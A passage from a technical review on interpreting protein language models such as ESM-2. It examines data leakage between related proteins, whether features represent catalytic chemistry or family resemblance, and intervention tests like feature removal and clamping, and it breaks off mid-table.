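A feature can pass a control for residue type without representing catalysis. Suppose it marks the catalytic serine of human trypsin-1 and none of the other serines. ESM-2 may encode the relation between that serine and the catalytic histidine and aspartate, or it may encode that the protein is a trypsin, with the feature marking the place where trypsins have a conserved serine. Both explanations predict the same activations on every working trypsin, so testing more of them cannot separate the two. Researchers need test proteins that share trypsin's family or its catalytic chemistry, but not both. They also need to know how closely those proteins are related to the ones they used to train or choose the detector.

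### Relatives on both sides of a split

Researchers usually train or choose a detector on one part of a dataset and score it on the rest. If they divide the proteins at random, most families end up in both parts. When a protein has four relatives in a dataset split into equal halves, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one is in the other half. With ten relatives, the chance is 1,023 in 1,024. A detector can then score well on a new protease by matching it to a relative and marking the corresponding residue.

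In the fold test that Liu and colleagues ran on ESMFold, only 135 of the 2,378 proteins lacked a close relative with the same label, so they had little effect on the average accuracy. A method that was right for 95% of the proteins with such a relative and only 40% of the others would be 92% accurate overall.

Liu and colleagues tested whether ESMFold's folding trunk adds information about folds and enzyme classes to what ESM-2 supplies. The trunk scored up to 0.08 higher or 0.08 lower than ESM-2, depending on how they summarised each protein's features, and they drew no conclusion.

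Leakage can also occur within a single protein. Liu and colleagues tested whether individual features predict how much a mutation destabilises a protein. With an ordinary split of the data, the features seemed to predict this, but the AUROC fell to 0.55 when Liu and colleagues kept all of each protein's mutations in the same part of the data. If most mutations in one protein are harmful and most in another are harmless, a classifier can do well just by telling the two proteins apart. They attribute the higher score from the ordinary split to this kind of leakage.

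The table lists ways of dividing the data, from least to most strict.

| Kept together | What can still appear in both parts | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Residues or mutations of one protein | Recognition of individual proteins |
| Each protein | Close relatives | Transfer between close relatives |
| Each group of similar sequences | Distant relatives with the same fold | Transfer across a family |
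| Each fold | Unrelated proteins with similar chemistry | Information shared by unrelated proteins |

A claim about catalytic chemistry needs a split by fold, because every other split lets a detector succeed through family resemblance.

### Grouping by sequence identity

Sequence identity is the share of aligned positions at which two proteins have the same amino acid. A clustering program keeps related proteins together by picking representative sequences and grouping each one with the sequences that resemble it closely enough. Researchers then assign each whole group to either training or testing. Setlur and colleagues used a 30% identity threshold and also required the match to cover 80% of both sequences. There is no agreed threshold, and *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used splits at 25% identity for secondary structure and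 heat stability, and at 40% for whether hamster cells can produce a protein.

Clustering reduces leakage but does not remove it. The program typically compares each sequence only with a representative of each group, so two proteins in different groups can be more similar than the threshold. A coverage rule can also separate relatives. For example, a protease domain of 240 residues covers only 40% of a 600-residue protein that contains the same domain, so the two would be put in different groups. Homologous proteases can also share a fold and the sequence G-D-S-G-G even when their overall identity is below 30%.

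For their scores on catalytic residues, Liu and colleagues used a different filter, based on the five-letter sequences two proteins share. The cut-off is reached when 30% of the five-letter sequences found in either protein occur in both. This is far more lenient than a cut-off of 30% identity, because all five letters have to match. If the differences between two proteins were spread evenly along the chain, the pair would reach the cut-off only at about 86% identity. In real families the differences tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but two trypsins with 50% identity could probably still end up on opposite sides of the split.

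The leniency matters less for Liu and colleagues' features than it would for a probe. Liu and colleagues used the labels only to choose one of 8,192 features that were already trained. A probe adjusts thousands of weights to fit the labels, so it can exploit related proteins much more thoroughly.

### Relatives in the language model's training data

ESM-2 has trained on relatives of most labelled proteins, however researchers split them. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, estimated how much this overlap contributes to contact prediction. Thorstenson started with 553 proteins whose structures became available in or after September 2022, later than the sequence release used to train ESM-2. Of these, 56 had no match of 50% identity or more in UniRef50, the clustered sequence database that supplied the training data. After Thorstenson removed short proteins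 and set some aside for choosing attention heads, 29 remained.

Two ways of reading contacts from ESM-2 were 30 to 36 percentage points less precise on these 29 proteins than on an established benchmark. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because the new proteins were also harder. The two datasets also defined contacts slightly differently, and 29 proteins is a small sample. The filter's rejection of nine in ten recent proteins may be more informative. A natural trypsin with no close match in the training data would be very hard to find.

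Training on a protein's relatives makes it harder to tell whether the model can identify which serine is catalytic in an unfamiliar protein or has stored the pattern from familiar ones. It does not invalidate a match between a feature and a catalytic residue, since the training used no labels.

### The case for stored evolutionary statistics

Simon and Zou rely on *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) when they describe protein language models as storing patterns of joint change. That study compared three explanations for ESM-2's success at predicting structure. The model might have learned the physics of folding, it might store separate statistics for each protein family and look up the right set, or it might store statistics for pairs of short segments that touch each other and reuse them across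 families.

Two findings are evidence against the view that ESM-2 has learned the physics of proteins. It does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data, although a protein's physics does not depend on how many relatives it has. ESMFold, which uses ESM-2 to predict structures, also makes implausible predictions for isoforms, versions of a protein that a cell makes by leaving out part of a gene's message. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded domain. One isoform of human myoglobin is missing two helices, yet ESMFold placed the remaining residues within 0.81 Å, on average, of their positions in the complete protein. The predicted structure exposes a patch of water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, and the real isoform is probably unfolded.

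Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no experimental structures of these isoforms exist to confirm the error. AlphaFold, which uses an alignment of related sequences, produced the same kind of structure, so the problem is not limited to language models. The result still suggests that these networks match a sequence to familiar proteins, even when the predicted structure is physically unlikely.

### The categorical Jacobian

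To compare ESM-2 with older statistical methods, Zhang and colleagues measured how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at every other position. They call the result the categorical Jacobian, and they turned it into predicted contacts as follows:

1. Run the original sequence through the model, and record its score for each of the twenty amino acids at every position.
2. Change position i to amino acid a, run the model again, and subtract the original scores:

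   J(i, a, j, b) = score of b at position j after the change − score of b at position j before it

3. Repeat this for every position and amino acid. A protein of 250 residues needs 4,750 altered sequences and gives 25 million values.
4. Centre the values on zero, and combine the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i.
5. Reduce the 400 values for each pair of positions to one number:

   S(i, j) = √(Σ J(i, a, j, b)²), summed over all a and b

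6. Subtract the score expected from the two positions' general tendency to score highly, which is the mean for i times the mean for j, divided by the mean of all scores.
7. Rank the pairs that are more than 24 positions apart, take the top L/2 for a protein of L residues, and count how many are in contact in the experimental structure.

In step 6, for example, a pair of positions might score 6 in a protein whose overall average score is 1.5, where the two positions average 3 and 2. The expected score is 3 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4, so the corrected score is 6 − 4 = 2.

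The older methods fit a linear model to an alignment of one family, in which corresponding positions of the related proteins share a column. The model gives each pair of positions 400 weights that describe which amino acids tend to occur together. Applying steps 1 to 3 to it returns exactly these weights, so researchers can compare the linear model directly with ESM-2.

On 1,431 proteins, average precision was 0.80 for the Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and 0.67 for the linear model. A contact predictor that used ESM-2's attention maps and was trained on known structures reached 0.87. The weights from ESM-2 and the linear model became more similar as ESM-2 grew, but the similarity levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

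Precision alone would not show whether ESM-2 uses evolutionary statistics or physics, because residues that touch would also affect each other in a physical model. The similarity of the weights is better evidence for statistics, since the linear model's weights come entirely from an alignment. However, Zhang and colleagues chose proteins with more than 1,000 related sequences, which provide plenty of evolutionary statistics, so the comparison cannot show what ESM-2 relies on when a protein has few relatives.

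### Contacts from short segments

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ESM-2 needs to recognise a whole family. They hid the entire sequence except for two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein, then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or at random, until the model predicted the contact again. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 residues on each side restored half of the contacts. For segments more than 100 positions apart, it took about 30. Revealing neighbouring residues was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing random ones.

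Contacts often reappeared suddenly. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, the model missed a contact between two helices with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side, but recovered it fully with 14. Of the segment pairs that recovered, 64% to 82% regained more than half of the contact signal after a single added residue. These jumps suggest that the model recognises a particular pair of segments once enough of their sequence is visible.

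Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much storage this would need. Statistics for every pair of positions in 20,000 families would take about 261 billion numbers. Keeping only four contacts per position reduces that to about 4 billion, close to the model size beyond which ESM-2 improves little. The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate depends on assumed averages. The experiments also do not rule out that the model stores whole folds, because a continuous stretch of neighbours could also help it identify the complete protein.

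For trypsin, stored segment pairs would fall between family resemblance and catalytic chemistry as an explanation. The segments around the catalytic histidine and serine touch in the fold, so ESM-2 could store the link between V-S-A-G-H-C and G-D-S-G-G. A feature based on that link would depend on two members of the triad but fail on subtilisin, where the corresponding segments are different. This is speculative, because Zhang and colleagues studied contacts and did not test catalytic residues.

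A model can store such statistics without representing how proteins are related. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* distinguishes between predicting likely residues from their context and inferring the evolutionary relationships that produced a set of sequences. A family detector needs only a recognisable pattern, not information about ancestry.

### Contacts after renaming the amino acids

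Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether ESM-2 works like the linear model. They renamed the amino acids consistently, as if every alanine became a leucine, every leucine a glutamate, and so on. Two columns of an alignment that vary together still do so after the renaming. Renaming only reorders the linear model's 400 weights for each pair of positions, so the sum of their squares and the predicted contacts stay the same.

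The table shows the share of each model's original top contacts that it still predicted after renaming. MSA Transformer is a language model that takes a whole alignment as input.

| Model | Random renaming | Swaps between similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100% | 100% |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1.5% | 65.5% |
| MSA Transformer | 14.7% | 53.6% |

The number of changed residues does not explain the difference between the two kinds of renaming. In cytochrome c, swaps between similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of ESM-2's predicted contacts. Putting random amino acids at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%.

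Batra and Keluskar conclude that high contact precision doesn't prove that a model computes contacts from joint patterns of change. That is fair about the computation, but it is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view. If ESM-2 stores statistics about particular amino acids, a randomly renamed sequence will match none of them. The linear model avoids this problem because the researchers refitted it to the renamed alignment. MSA Transformer takes the renamed alignment as input, but it was trained on natural sequences and the researchers did not retrain it. Random renaming also doesn't test whether a model uses physics, because the new sequence describes a different molecule that would probably not fold the same way.

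The swaps between similar amino acids are more informative. In ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues, they changed 64 positions and produced a sequence unknown in nature. ESM-2 still predicted about two-thirds of the original contacts, more than it could by matching exact strings of letters. In protein G B1, another small protein, it predicted only 7%. The sample was just nine short proteins, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

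In trypsin, these swaps would change the catalytic serine to threonine and the aspartate to glutamate, and leave the histidine unchanged. Threonine at the serine position nearly destroys the enzyme's activity, so a feature that still marked that position strongly would reflect the fold or the family more than the chemistry.

### The catalytic detector on single-sequence structures

The most direct evidence about catalytic residues is that Liu and colleagues' detector fell to near chance (0.51 to 0.62) on structures AlphaFold predicted from single sequences. This fits their view that the signal is evolutionary, and would be surprising if the detector needed only a sequence.

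Inaccurate structures could also explain the fall. Zhang and colleagues describe alignments as central to AlphaFold's method, so without them many of the predicted folds may be wrong. A detector of real catalytic geometry would then fail too, because the three residues would no longer be in the right places. This is plausible because, in Liu and colleagues' study of disease proteins, the scores of ESMFold's trunk features fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 in regions predicted with low confidence, even though ESM-2 was still supplying information. Repeating the test only on single-sequence structures that closely match experimental ones would help decide between the explanations.

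### Generic and family-specific features

The evidence for stored statistics is compatible with some features not being tied to a single family. Adams and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 and concluded that it represents a protein with a combination of generic and family-specific features. They tested whether each feature's activation could predict which proteins belong to an InterPro family, using Swiss-Prot proteins clustered at 30% identity. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7.

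One generic feature responds to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins from many families. Others respond to the beginnings of helices or to helices buried inside the protein. These features show that ESM-2 represents some properties that unrelated proteins share, so it could in principle also have a shared representation of catalytic triads.

One family-specific feature activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. A biologist who looked only at beta-lactamases might reasonably mistake it for a general helix feature. This is the closest published parallel to the catalytic serine problem, although it concerns a protein's shape rather than its chemistry.

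A feature can fail the test for family specificity without representing the chemistry of the triad. Suppose a feature marked every trypsin and every subtilisin, in equal numbers, and nothing else. As a detector of trypsins it would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.67 and it would not count as family-specific. Such a feature may represent the chemistry the two families share, or it may respond to each family for unrelated reasons.

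The proportion of family-specific features also depends on the autoencoder and the layer of ESM-2. Adams and colleagues found more of them when they allowed fewer features to be active at once, enlarged the dictionary, or used early-to-middle layers. The proportion therefore doesn't measure how far ESM-2 relies on family membership.

The average scores in Liu and colleagues' study are stronger evidence that information about active sites extends beyond single families. The active-site feature they chose by raw AUROC had an average AUROC of 0.863 over whole proteins. A feature scores 0.5 on any protein where it is silent, so even if this one scored perfectly on all the others, it could be silent in at most 27% of proteins. It therefore can't be a detector for one small family, but it may not detect catalytic chemistry either, because a feature for conserved residues or surface pockets could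 also work across many families.

Mutations provide further evidence that features track function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that mutations that silence a feature at more positions cause greater loss of function in deep mutational scans, which were not used in training. Features that track family resemblance might show the same pattern, since damaging mutations often make a protein less like its relatives.

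Liu and colleagues' results on human disease mutations suggest that features add little to telling harmful mutations from harmless ones. The change in their trunk features separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.75. The probability that a language model assigns to the mutated residue reached 0.887 without using any named feature.

ESM-2's training objective also does little to encourage a general triad feature. If the model can use family resemblance to predict a trypsin's masked catalytic serine with a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, and information about the triad could hardly reduce it. Such a feature would help most in enzymes with few relatives in the training data, where predictions from family resemblance are weaker, so researchers looking for it should include small, unusual families as well as the abundant trypsins.

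### A proposed test on five proteins

A test set can separate the remaining explanations if it includes both enzymes that evolved the triad independently and relatives of trypsin that have different active-site residues. None of the studies discussed here reports results for a catalytic-residue detector on such a set, so the table describes a proposed test. It shows which residues each kind of detector should mark. The family detector marks the position corresponding to trypsin's catalytic serine in every relative.

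| Detector | Trypsin | Subtilisin | Alpha/beta hydrolase | Poliovirus 3C protease | Haptoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serine | All serines | All serines | All serines | All serines, not the catalytic cysteine | All serines |
| Motif G-D-S-G-G | Catalytic serine | None | None | None | None |
| Family | Catalytic serine | None | None | Catalytic cysteine, if it covers the whole fold | Alanine in place of the serine |
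| Triad chemistry | Catalytic serine | Catalytic serine | Catalytic serine | Catalytic cysteine | None |

Trypsin, the usual test case, distinguishes only the serine detector from the others. Subtilisin and the hydrolase distinguish triad chemistry from both the family and the exact motif. Haptoglobin is inactive but belongs to the family, so a feature that marks its alanine is detecting the family. An unmarked alanine is less informative, because three of the four detectors would give that result.

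The 3C protease is needed to distinguish a triad detector from a looser motif detector that marks any serine between small residues. The two could give the same results on the first three proteins, but the motif detector would miss the 3C protease's cysteine. A family detector that covers the whole fold would mark that cysteine, but it would also mark haptoglobin's alanine and miss subtilisin.

Testing all five proteins would not distinguish a detector that requires the whole triad, including the serine, from the loose motif detector. Testing subtilisin with alanine in place of its catalytic histidine could distinguish them. This mutation leaves the sequence around the serine unchanged, but Carter and Wells measured a two-million-fold loss of activity. A triad detector should respond much less to the serine in this mutant, while a motif detector should respond about as strongly as before.

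The training proteins matter as much as the test proteins. A probe trained on trypsins, subtilisins and hydrolases together can learn separate cues for each family and combine them in one set of weights. It would mark the catalytic serine in all three without using anything they share. Researchers should train the probe only on proteins with trypsin's fold and test it on subtilisins and hydrolases. Autoencoder features are learned without labels, but researchers should still use only trypsins to choose which feature to test.

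Otherwise chance becomes a serious problem, because there are few independent folds to test. If subtilisin and the hydrolase each had 20 serines, a feature that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 400 chance of putting the catalytic one first in both. In a dictionary of 10,240 features, about 26 would do so by luck. Adding another unrelated fold would reduce that to about one. Adding a hundred more subtilisins would help much less, because a feature that happens to fit one subtilisin will probably fit its relatives too.

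## Whether the model uses what it encodes

A feature can match catalytic residues across unrelated folds and pass the controls for residue type and conservation, yet have no effect on the model's predictions. These tests compare the feature's activity with facts about proteins, so finding out whether the model uses the feature requires intervening on that activity and checking whether the predictions change.

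### Why a matching feature may have no effect

Researchers train an autoencoder to reconstruct embeddings, so it can learn a feature for any direction in which embeddings vary. Later layers of the language model multiply the embedding by their own weights. If those weights map a direction to zero, a feature in that direction has no effect on later computation, even if the feature closely matches a site on the protein.

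The model may also have other sources for the same information. In the dictionary that Setlur and colleagues trained on layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2, an average of 252 features are active at each residue. If several of them mark the same site, the model may perform just as well without one of them.

By the layer where a feature appears, attention may already have carried the relevant information to the positions where it is used. Simon and Zou point out that their analysis covers only visible residues, whereas the model's main task is to predict hidden ones. A feature on a visible catalytic serine can help predict a hidden histidine only if an attention head carries that information to the histidine's position.

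The rebuilt embeddings in InterPLM preserved over 98% of the model's performance, but that figure is for the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show which features the performance depends on.

### Removing, clamping and mutating

To remove a feature, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run a protein through the model with one residue hidden, and record the probability of the correct amino acid there.
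2. Run it again, stop at the chosen layer, and convert each embedding into features.
3. Set the feature to zero wherever it is active, and rebuild the embeddings.
4. Add back the part of each original embedding that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Otherwise its errors would add to the effect of the removal.
5. Run the remaining layers and record how much the probability changes.

Clamping follows the same steps but sets the feature to a chosen value c. Both amount to

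new embedding = h + (c − f) × d

where h is the original embedding, f is the feature's activation and d is its direction. Removal is the case c = 0. If a feature has an activation of 0.2 and researchers clamp it to 1, they add 0.8 × d.

Removing a feature tests whether the model depends on it in proteins where it is normally active, while clamping it tests whether it can produce an effect where it is weak or absent. The results can differ because a feature clamped to an artificially high value may change predictions that it never influences at its natural strength.

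Researchers can intervene on the input without an autoencoder by mutating a residue, such as serine 200 of human trypsin-1 to alanine, and comparing the model's predictions or features at other positions before and after. The categorical Jacobian repeats this comparison for every amino acid at every position. Because a mutation changes everything the model receives about that residue, this method cannot attribute an effect to a single feature.

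| Intervention | What researchers measure | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Lost probability at hidden residues, or changes in later features | An equally large change in another direction at the same residues |
| Clamping | Changes in predicted residues or generated proteins | The same procedure without the clamp, and a clamp on a feature for a simpler property |
| Mutation | Changes in predictions or features elsewhere | The same substitution at an equally conserved residue of the same type |

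### Periodic glycines

Simon and Zou tested clamping on collagen, a structural protein in which every third residue is glycine. They chose three features that activate on these repeated glycines. Their test sequence was methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden residue and two more prolines. The hidden residue was three places after the glycine, where collagen would have the next glycine.

They clamped the features only at the visible glycine, setting each to multiples of its highest natural activation. Higher clamp values raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. In longer tests, the effect continued over several more repeats but weakened with distance.

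For comparison, Simon and Zou clamped three features that detect glycine wherever it occurs, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. These changed the prediction only at the clamped residue. This is a good comparison because both sets of features respond to glycine, but only the periodic features should affect a position three places away. It rules out the possibility that any strong push towards glycine would spread along the chain.

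Simon and Zou chose such a simple pattern because they could check the result from the sequence alone. Most biological concepts have no equally clear test of whether a changed prediction is correct. In text models, researchers can often clamp a feature throughout a passage, but protein features seldom stay active across a whole domain. Simon and Zou therefore also wanted to know whether a change at one residue could affect another.

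The experiment shows that a feature at one residue can influence a prediction at a distance, but the effect occurred within a regular repeat and faded along the chain. The catalytic histidine and serine of human trypsin-1 are 137 positions apart, and no repeat connects them.

### Antibody features that match but do not steer

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, found that a feature's close match to a biological concept does not guarantee that adjusting the feature will control what the model generates. They studied p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that generates antibody sequences one residue at a time. Cells assemble the gene for an antibody's heavy chain from V, D and J segments. The researchers tried to make p-IgGen use one J segment, IGHJ4, more often.

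The first autoencoders were conventional ones, which keep the 32 largest activations at each residue. A probe on all the features identified IGHJ4 with an F1 of 0.98. The best single feature reached 0.93 to 0.95 in the first three layers and 0.752 in the last. Labelling every sequence as IGHJ4 would score about 0.51, so the match in the last layer was real but moderate.

Haque and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the embeddings, and generated 1,000 sequences at each strength. None of the three last-layer features that best matched IGHJ4 reliably increased the share of sequences with IGHJ4. They report similar failures in other layers and for other genes but do not show the data, so the evidence is weakest for the features with the closest matches.

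Two of these features may have failed because they activate too late in the sequence. They activate on a glycine and a glutamine that all human heavy-chain J segments share, and p-IgGen has already generated the residues just before them, which distinguish IGHJ4 from the other segments. A feature there can identify the segment accurately without having influenced which one the model generated. Haque and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder split a broad concept into several narrow features, so increasing one of them has little effect.

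They then trained ordered autoencoders, whose features have a fixed ranking. Training penalises the reconstruction error from the first feature alone, the first two, the first three, and so on, with more weight on the smaller sets. Features early in the ranking therefore tend to represent broad properties. Among the first 50, feature 12 was associated with IGHJ4 and feature 49 with its absence.

Steering with either feature changed the share of IGHJ4 in the expected direction. The correlation between steering strength and that share was 0.943 for feature 12 and −0.980 for feature 49, so the share changed steadily, but these values don't measure how much it changed. The steered sequences still looked like antibodies. A standard numbering program recognised all 1,000 in one test set, and ESM-2 rated them about as plausible as natural ones. Ordered features also steered two other antibody models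 towards a different segment, IGHJ6, with correlations of 0.872 and 0.986.

The ordered features were harder to interpret because they activated at scattered positions along the chain. A researcher who kept only features with local activations would probably have discarded the two that worked.

The experiment doesn't establish that ordering caused the better control. For p-IgGen, the ordered dictionary was a quarter the size of the conventional one and was trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million. Haque and colleagues also selected the ordered dictionary's features partly by rank, not just by how well they matched IGHJ4. A fairer comparison would use dictionaries of equal size, trained on the same data and searched in the same way.

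### Zinc fingers and helices

Hinjos and Urcelay tried to make the smallest ESM-2 model generate particular structures by clamping features. Large clamps can produce embeddings unlike any the model normally computes, so they trained a second network, a generative latent prior, on the model's natural embeddings. This network mixes a clamped embedding with random noise and then removes the noise step by step, which brings the embedding closer to natural ones.

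For each structure, they chose the feature that detected it with the highest F1. They started with random sequences of 25 to 40 residues, hid every position, clamped the feature, and sampled a new sequence from the model's predictions. They did this 100 times and kept the sequence from the round in which the feature was most active. The table gives averages over 100 such runs per setting. A partial zinc-finger match is any alignment with Pfam's model of the common type of zinc finger, in which two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion.

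| Clamp value | Helix content, uncorrected | Helix content, corrected | Partial zinc-finger matches, uncorrected | Partial zinc-finger matches, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 77% | 65% | 67% |
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 76% | 77% | 83% | 99% |
| 5 | 72% | 75% | 82% | 93% |

The zinc-finger feature was the best of the detectors, with an F1 of 0.907, but no sequence contained a complete zinc finger at any clamping setting. The partial matches are weak evidence that clamping worked, since about two-thirds of the sequences had one without it. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the increase in partial matches under clamping to extra histidines.

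The comparison with unclamped sequences weakens the apparent success with helix content. With the correction, helix content was already 77% without a clamp and never rose above 80% with one. Without the correction, it rose from 54% to 73%, but part of that gain may come from how Hinjos and Urcelay chose sequences. For clamped sequences, they kept the round out of 100 in which the feature was most active, but for unclamped ones they kept the last round. Choosing unclamped sequences the same way would separate the effect of this choice from that of the clamp.

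They found a similar problem when they steered hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water. At a steering strength of zero, the correction alone made proteins more hydrophobic, whether their initial hydrophobicity was high or low. They therefore subtracted the result of steering down from the result of steering up, which cancels any shift common to both.

Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the zinc-finger failure to how clamping works. Clamping a feature pushes each position towards certain amino acids. This can favour a helix, because helices depend mainly on nearby residues, but a zinc finger needs four particular residues at the right spacing. With every position hidden and the model's predictions sampled separately, nothing coordinates the four choices. The result therefore doesn't prove that ESM-2 ignores the feature. A fairer test would take a natural zinc finger, leave three of its four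 zinc-binding residues visible, and measure whether removing the feature makes the fourth harder to predict.

Their study also shows that the best feature for detecting a property may not be the best one for controlling it. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* instead describes shortlisting features related to enzyme activity and then testing them by intervention. Clamping or removing the key features during generation increased predicted enzyme activity. The increase could partly reflect flaws in the predictor, so laboratory measurements are needed to confirm that the enzymes work better.

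### Two controls in ESMFold's trunk

The apparent size of an effect depends heavily on the control. Liu and colleagues tested links between features at different depths of ESMFold's folding trunk. They first used gradients to estimate which earlier features influence which later ones. For each proposed link, they then removed the earlier feature at the residues where it was active and measured the change in the later one.

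Across 1,063 cases, removing the feature moved the partner 56.6 times as much as a control change of the same size. When the control also matched the removal in direction, the ratio fell to 1.42.

To see why, consider a simplified partner that responds to one direction in the embedding. Its response to a change is proportional to

size of the change × cosine of the angle between the change and that direction

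The trunk represents each residue with 1,024 numbers. In that many dimensions, a random change is usually nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A removal with a cosine of 0.6 would therefore move the partner about 20 times as much as a random change of the same size. The stricter control eliminates this difference by matching the removal's cosine.

The next table rescales the published ratios so that the effect of removing the feature is 100. It also includes a separate test of 1,129 cases in the trunk's pair representation, which holds a set of numbers for every pair of residues.

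| Change | Single residues | Residue pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the feature | 100 | 100 |
| Control matched on size and direction | 70 | 61 |
| Control matched on size only | 1.8 | 3.2 |

For single residues, the stricter control produced about 70% of the effect of removing the feature. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the removal effect to the control effect is 1.38 to 1.47. However, removal had the larger effect in only 62% of cases for single residues, compared with 88% for pairs.

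The stricter control may understate the earlier feature's importance. If a feature points in the direction its partner responds to, that overlap could be how the trunk passes information forward. It could also mean that both dictionaries contain a feature for the same property, which persists from one block to the next. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a link beyond this overlap, so it better supports the claim that one feature helps compute another.

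Removing a feature also changed the predicted distances between residues, 3.70 times as much as the stricter control did in the single-residue test and 1.81 times as much in the pair test. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the folding output stayed consistent when they removed any single feature, and they conclude that many features together influence the final structure. A feature can therefore affect later computations without being necessary for the fold.

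### Changes in predicted contacts

Setlur and colleagues removed features that match a geometric property to test whether those features affect ESM-2's predicted contacts. They began with f/373, a layer-4 feature whose activity is best predicted by how far apart along the chain a residue's neighbours in the fold are. For the 20 proteins that activated it most, they recalculated the contact map with the feature at 11 strengths, from its full value down to zero.

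Setlur and colleagues found that the predicted contact geometry changed in proportion to how much of the feature they removed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because small changes in almost any direction would have roughly proportional effects. It is also unclear whether removing the feature increases or decreases the number of predicted contacts. In the main text, they report fewer contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart, but in the figure caption they report more contacts between residues 25 to 48 positions apart.

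In a larger test, they set 200 features to zero across 947 proteins. Many of the removals shifted the relevant contact measure more than removing control features did. The controls were active about as often as the tested features but had different geometric targets. They do not describe matching the controls for the size or direction of the change, and the ESMFold results suggest this could matter a lot.

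Setlur and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The evidence connects some geometric features with the model's output, which the matching tests could not do. But a contact map includes thousands of residue pairs, so a change in typical contact distances would not show whether ESM-2 still predicts that the three catalytic residues of a protease are close together.

### Features and measured mutations

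Mutations let researchers compare changes inside the model with effects in real proteins. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* describes autoencoders trained on embeddings of unmutated proteins, whose features were matched to annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". For each single substitution, the researchers counted the positions where a matched feature fell below its activation in the unmutated protein. The count was higher for substitutions that caused greater loss of function in deep mutational scans.

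In five scans of kinase activity, the loss of feature activity was concentrated in subdomain IX, a region whose disruption is known to impair kinases severely. This agreement is more informative than the overall trend because it identifies a location. However, it does not single out the catalytic residues, since the main catalytic aspartate is in subdomain VIb and subdomain IX helps hold the catalytic loop in place. The five scans also cover only one protein family, so they are not five independent confirmations.

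The researchers changed the input and measured the features, so the results show that harmful mutations affect the features, but not that the features affect ESM-2's predictions. A drastic substitution might also disturb most of the embedding, which would reduce the activity of features unrelated to function as well. Counting the losses in unmatched features with similar activity would test for this.

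Liu and colleagues compared feature changes with a simpler score on human variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their medical interpretations. The simpler score uses the model's own predictions with the mutated position hidden:

score = ln(probability of the new amino acid ÷ probability of the original)

For example, if the model gives serine a probability of 0.9 and alanine 0.001, changing the serine to alanine scores about −6.8. The table shows how well each measure separated harmful variants from harmless ones.

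| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of features active before the mutation | About 0.5 |
| Change in InterPLM's features | 0.731 |
| Change in ESMFold's trunk features | About 0.75 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.887 |

Sequence likelihood clearly performed best, so a clinic that only needed a ranking would have little reason to use the features. The features could still help explain why a variant is harmful, by indicating whether it disturbs a binding site or a disulfide bond, but only if they are labeled correctly.

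The gap does not prove that the model ignores the features. The change scores summarise many features without accounting for which of them matter, whereas the model's final layers combine information using weights learned in training. To test whether a feature contributes to the likelihood score, researchers would have to remove it and measure how much that score changes for harmful and harmless variants.

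### A removal test for the catalytic triad

Suppose a feature activates at serine 200 of human trypsin-1, and a researcher claims that it represents the catalytic triad. If the model uses the feature that way, removing it should make the other two triad residues harder to predict. The researcher would hide histidine 63, remove the feature at serine 200, and measure how much the log-probability of histidine falls. They would then restore the histidine and repeat the test with aspartate 107.

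The sequence around the histidine may make it too easy to predict. If the model gives histidine a probability of 0.99 because of the neighbouring V-S-A-G and C, removing the feature will have little visible effect. Hiding some of those neighbours until the probability is near 0.5 would make an effect easier to detect. Using proteases with few relatives in the training data would also help.

Hiding serine 200 in the input shows the largest effect to expect from removing the feature. Suppose hiding the serine lowers the probability of histidine from 0.50 to 0.22, while removing the feature lowers it only to 0.41. On a logarithmic scale, the feature accounts for about a quarter of the serine's influence. Some of the remaining influence may have reached position 63 in earlier layers, before the feature appeared, so the researcher should repeat the test at several layers.

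The controls should include changes of the same size at serine 200 in the directions of other features, such as a feature for serines in general and one for the trypsin family. Matching direction is harder than in ESMFold because the change and the prediction are at different residues. The researcher could choose control changes that the next layer's attention heads pass on to position 63 about as strongly as the change being tested. The researcher should also measure predictions at equally conserved residues outside the triad, such as the cysteines in disulfide bonds.

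| Role of the feature | Histidine 63 and aspartate 107 | Equally conserved residues elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
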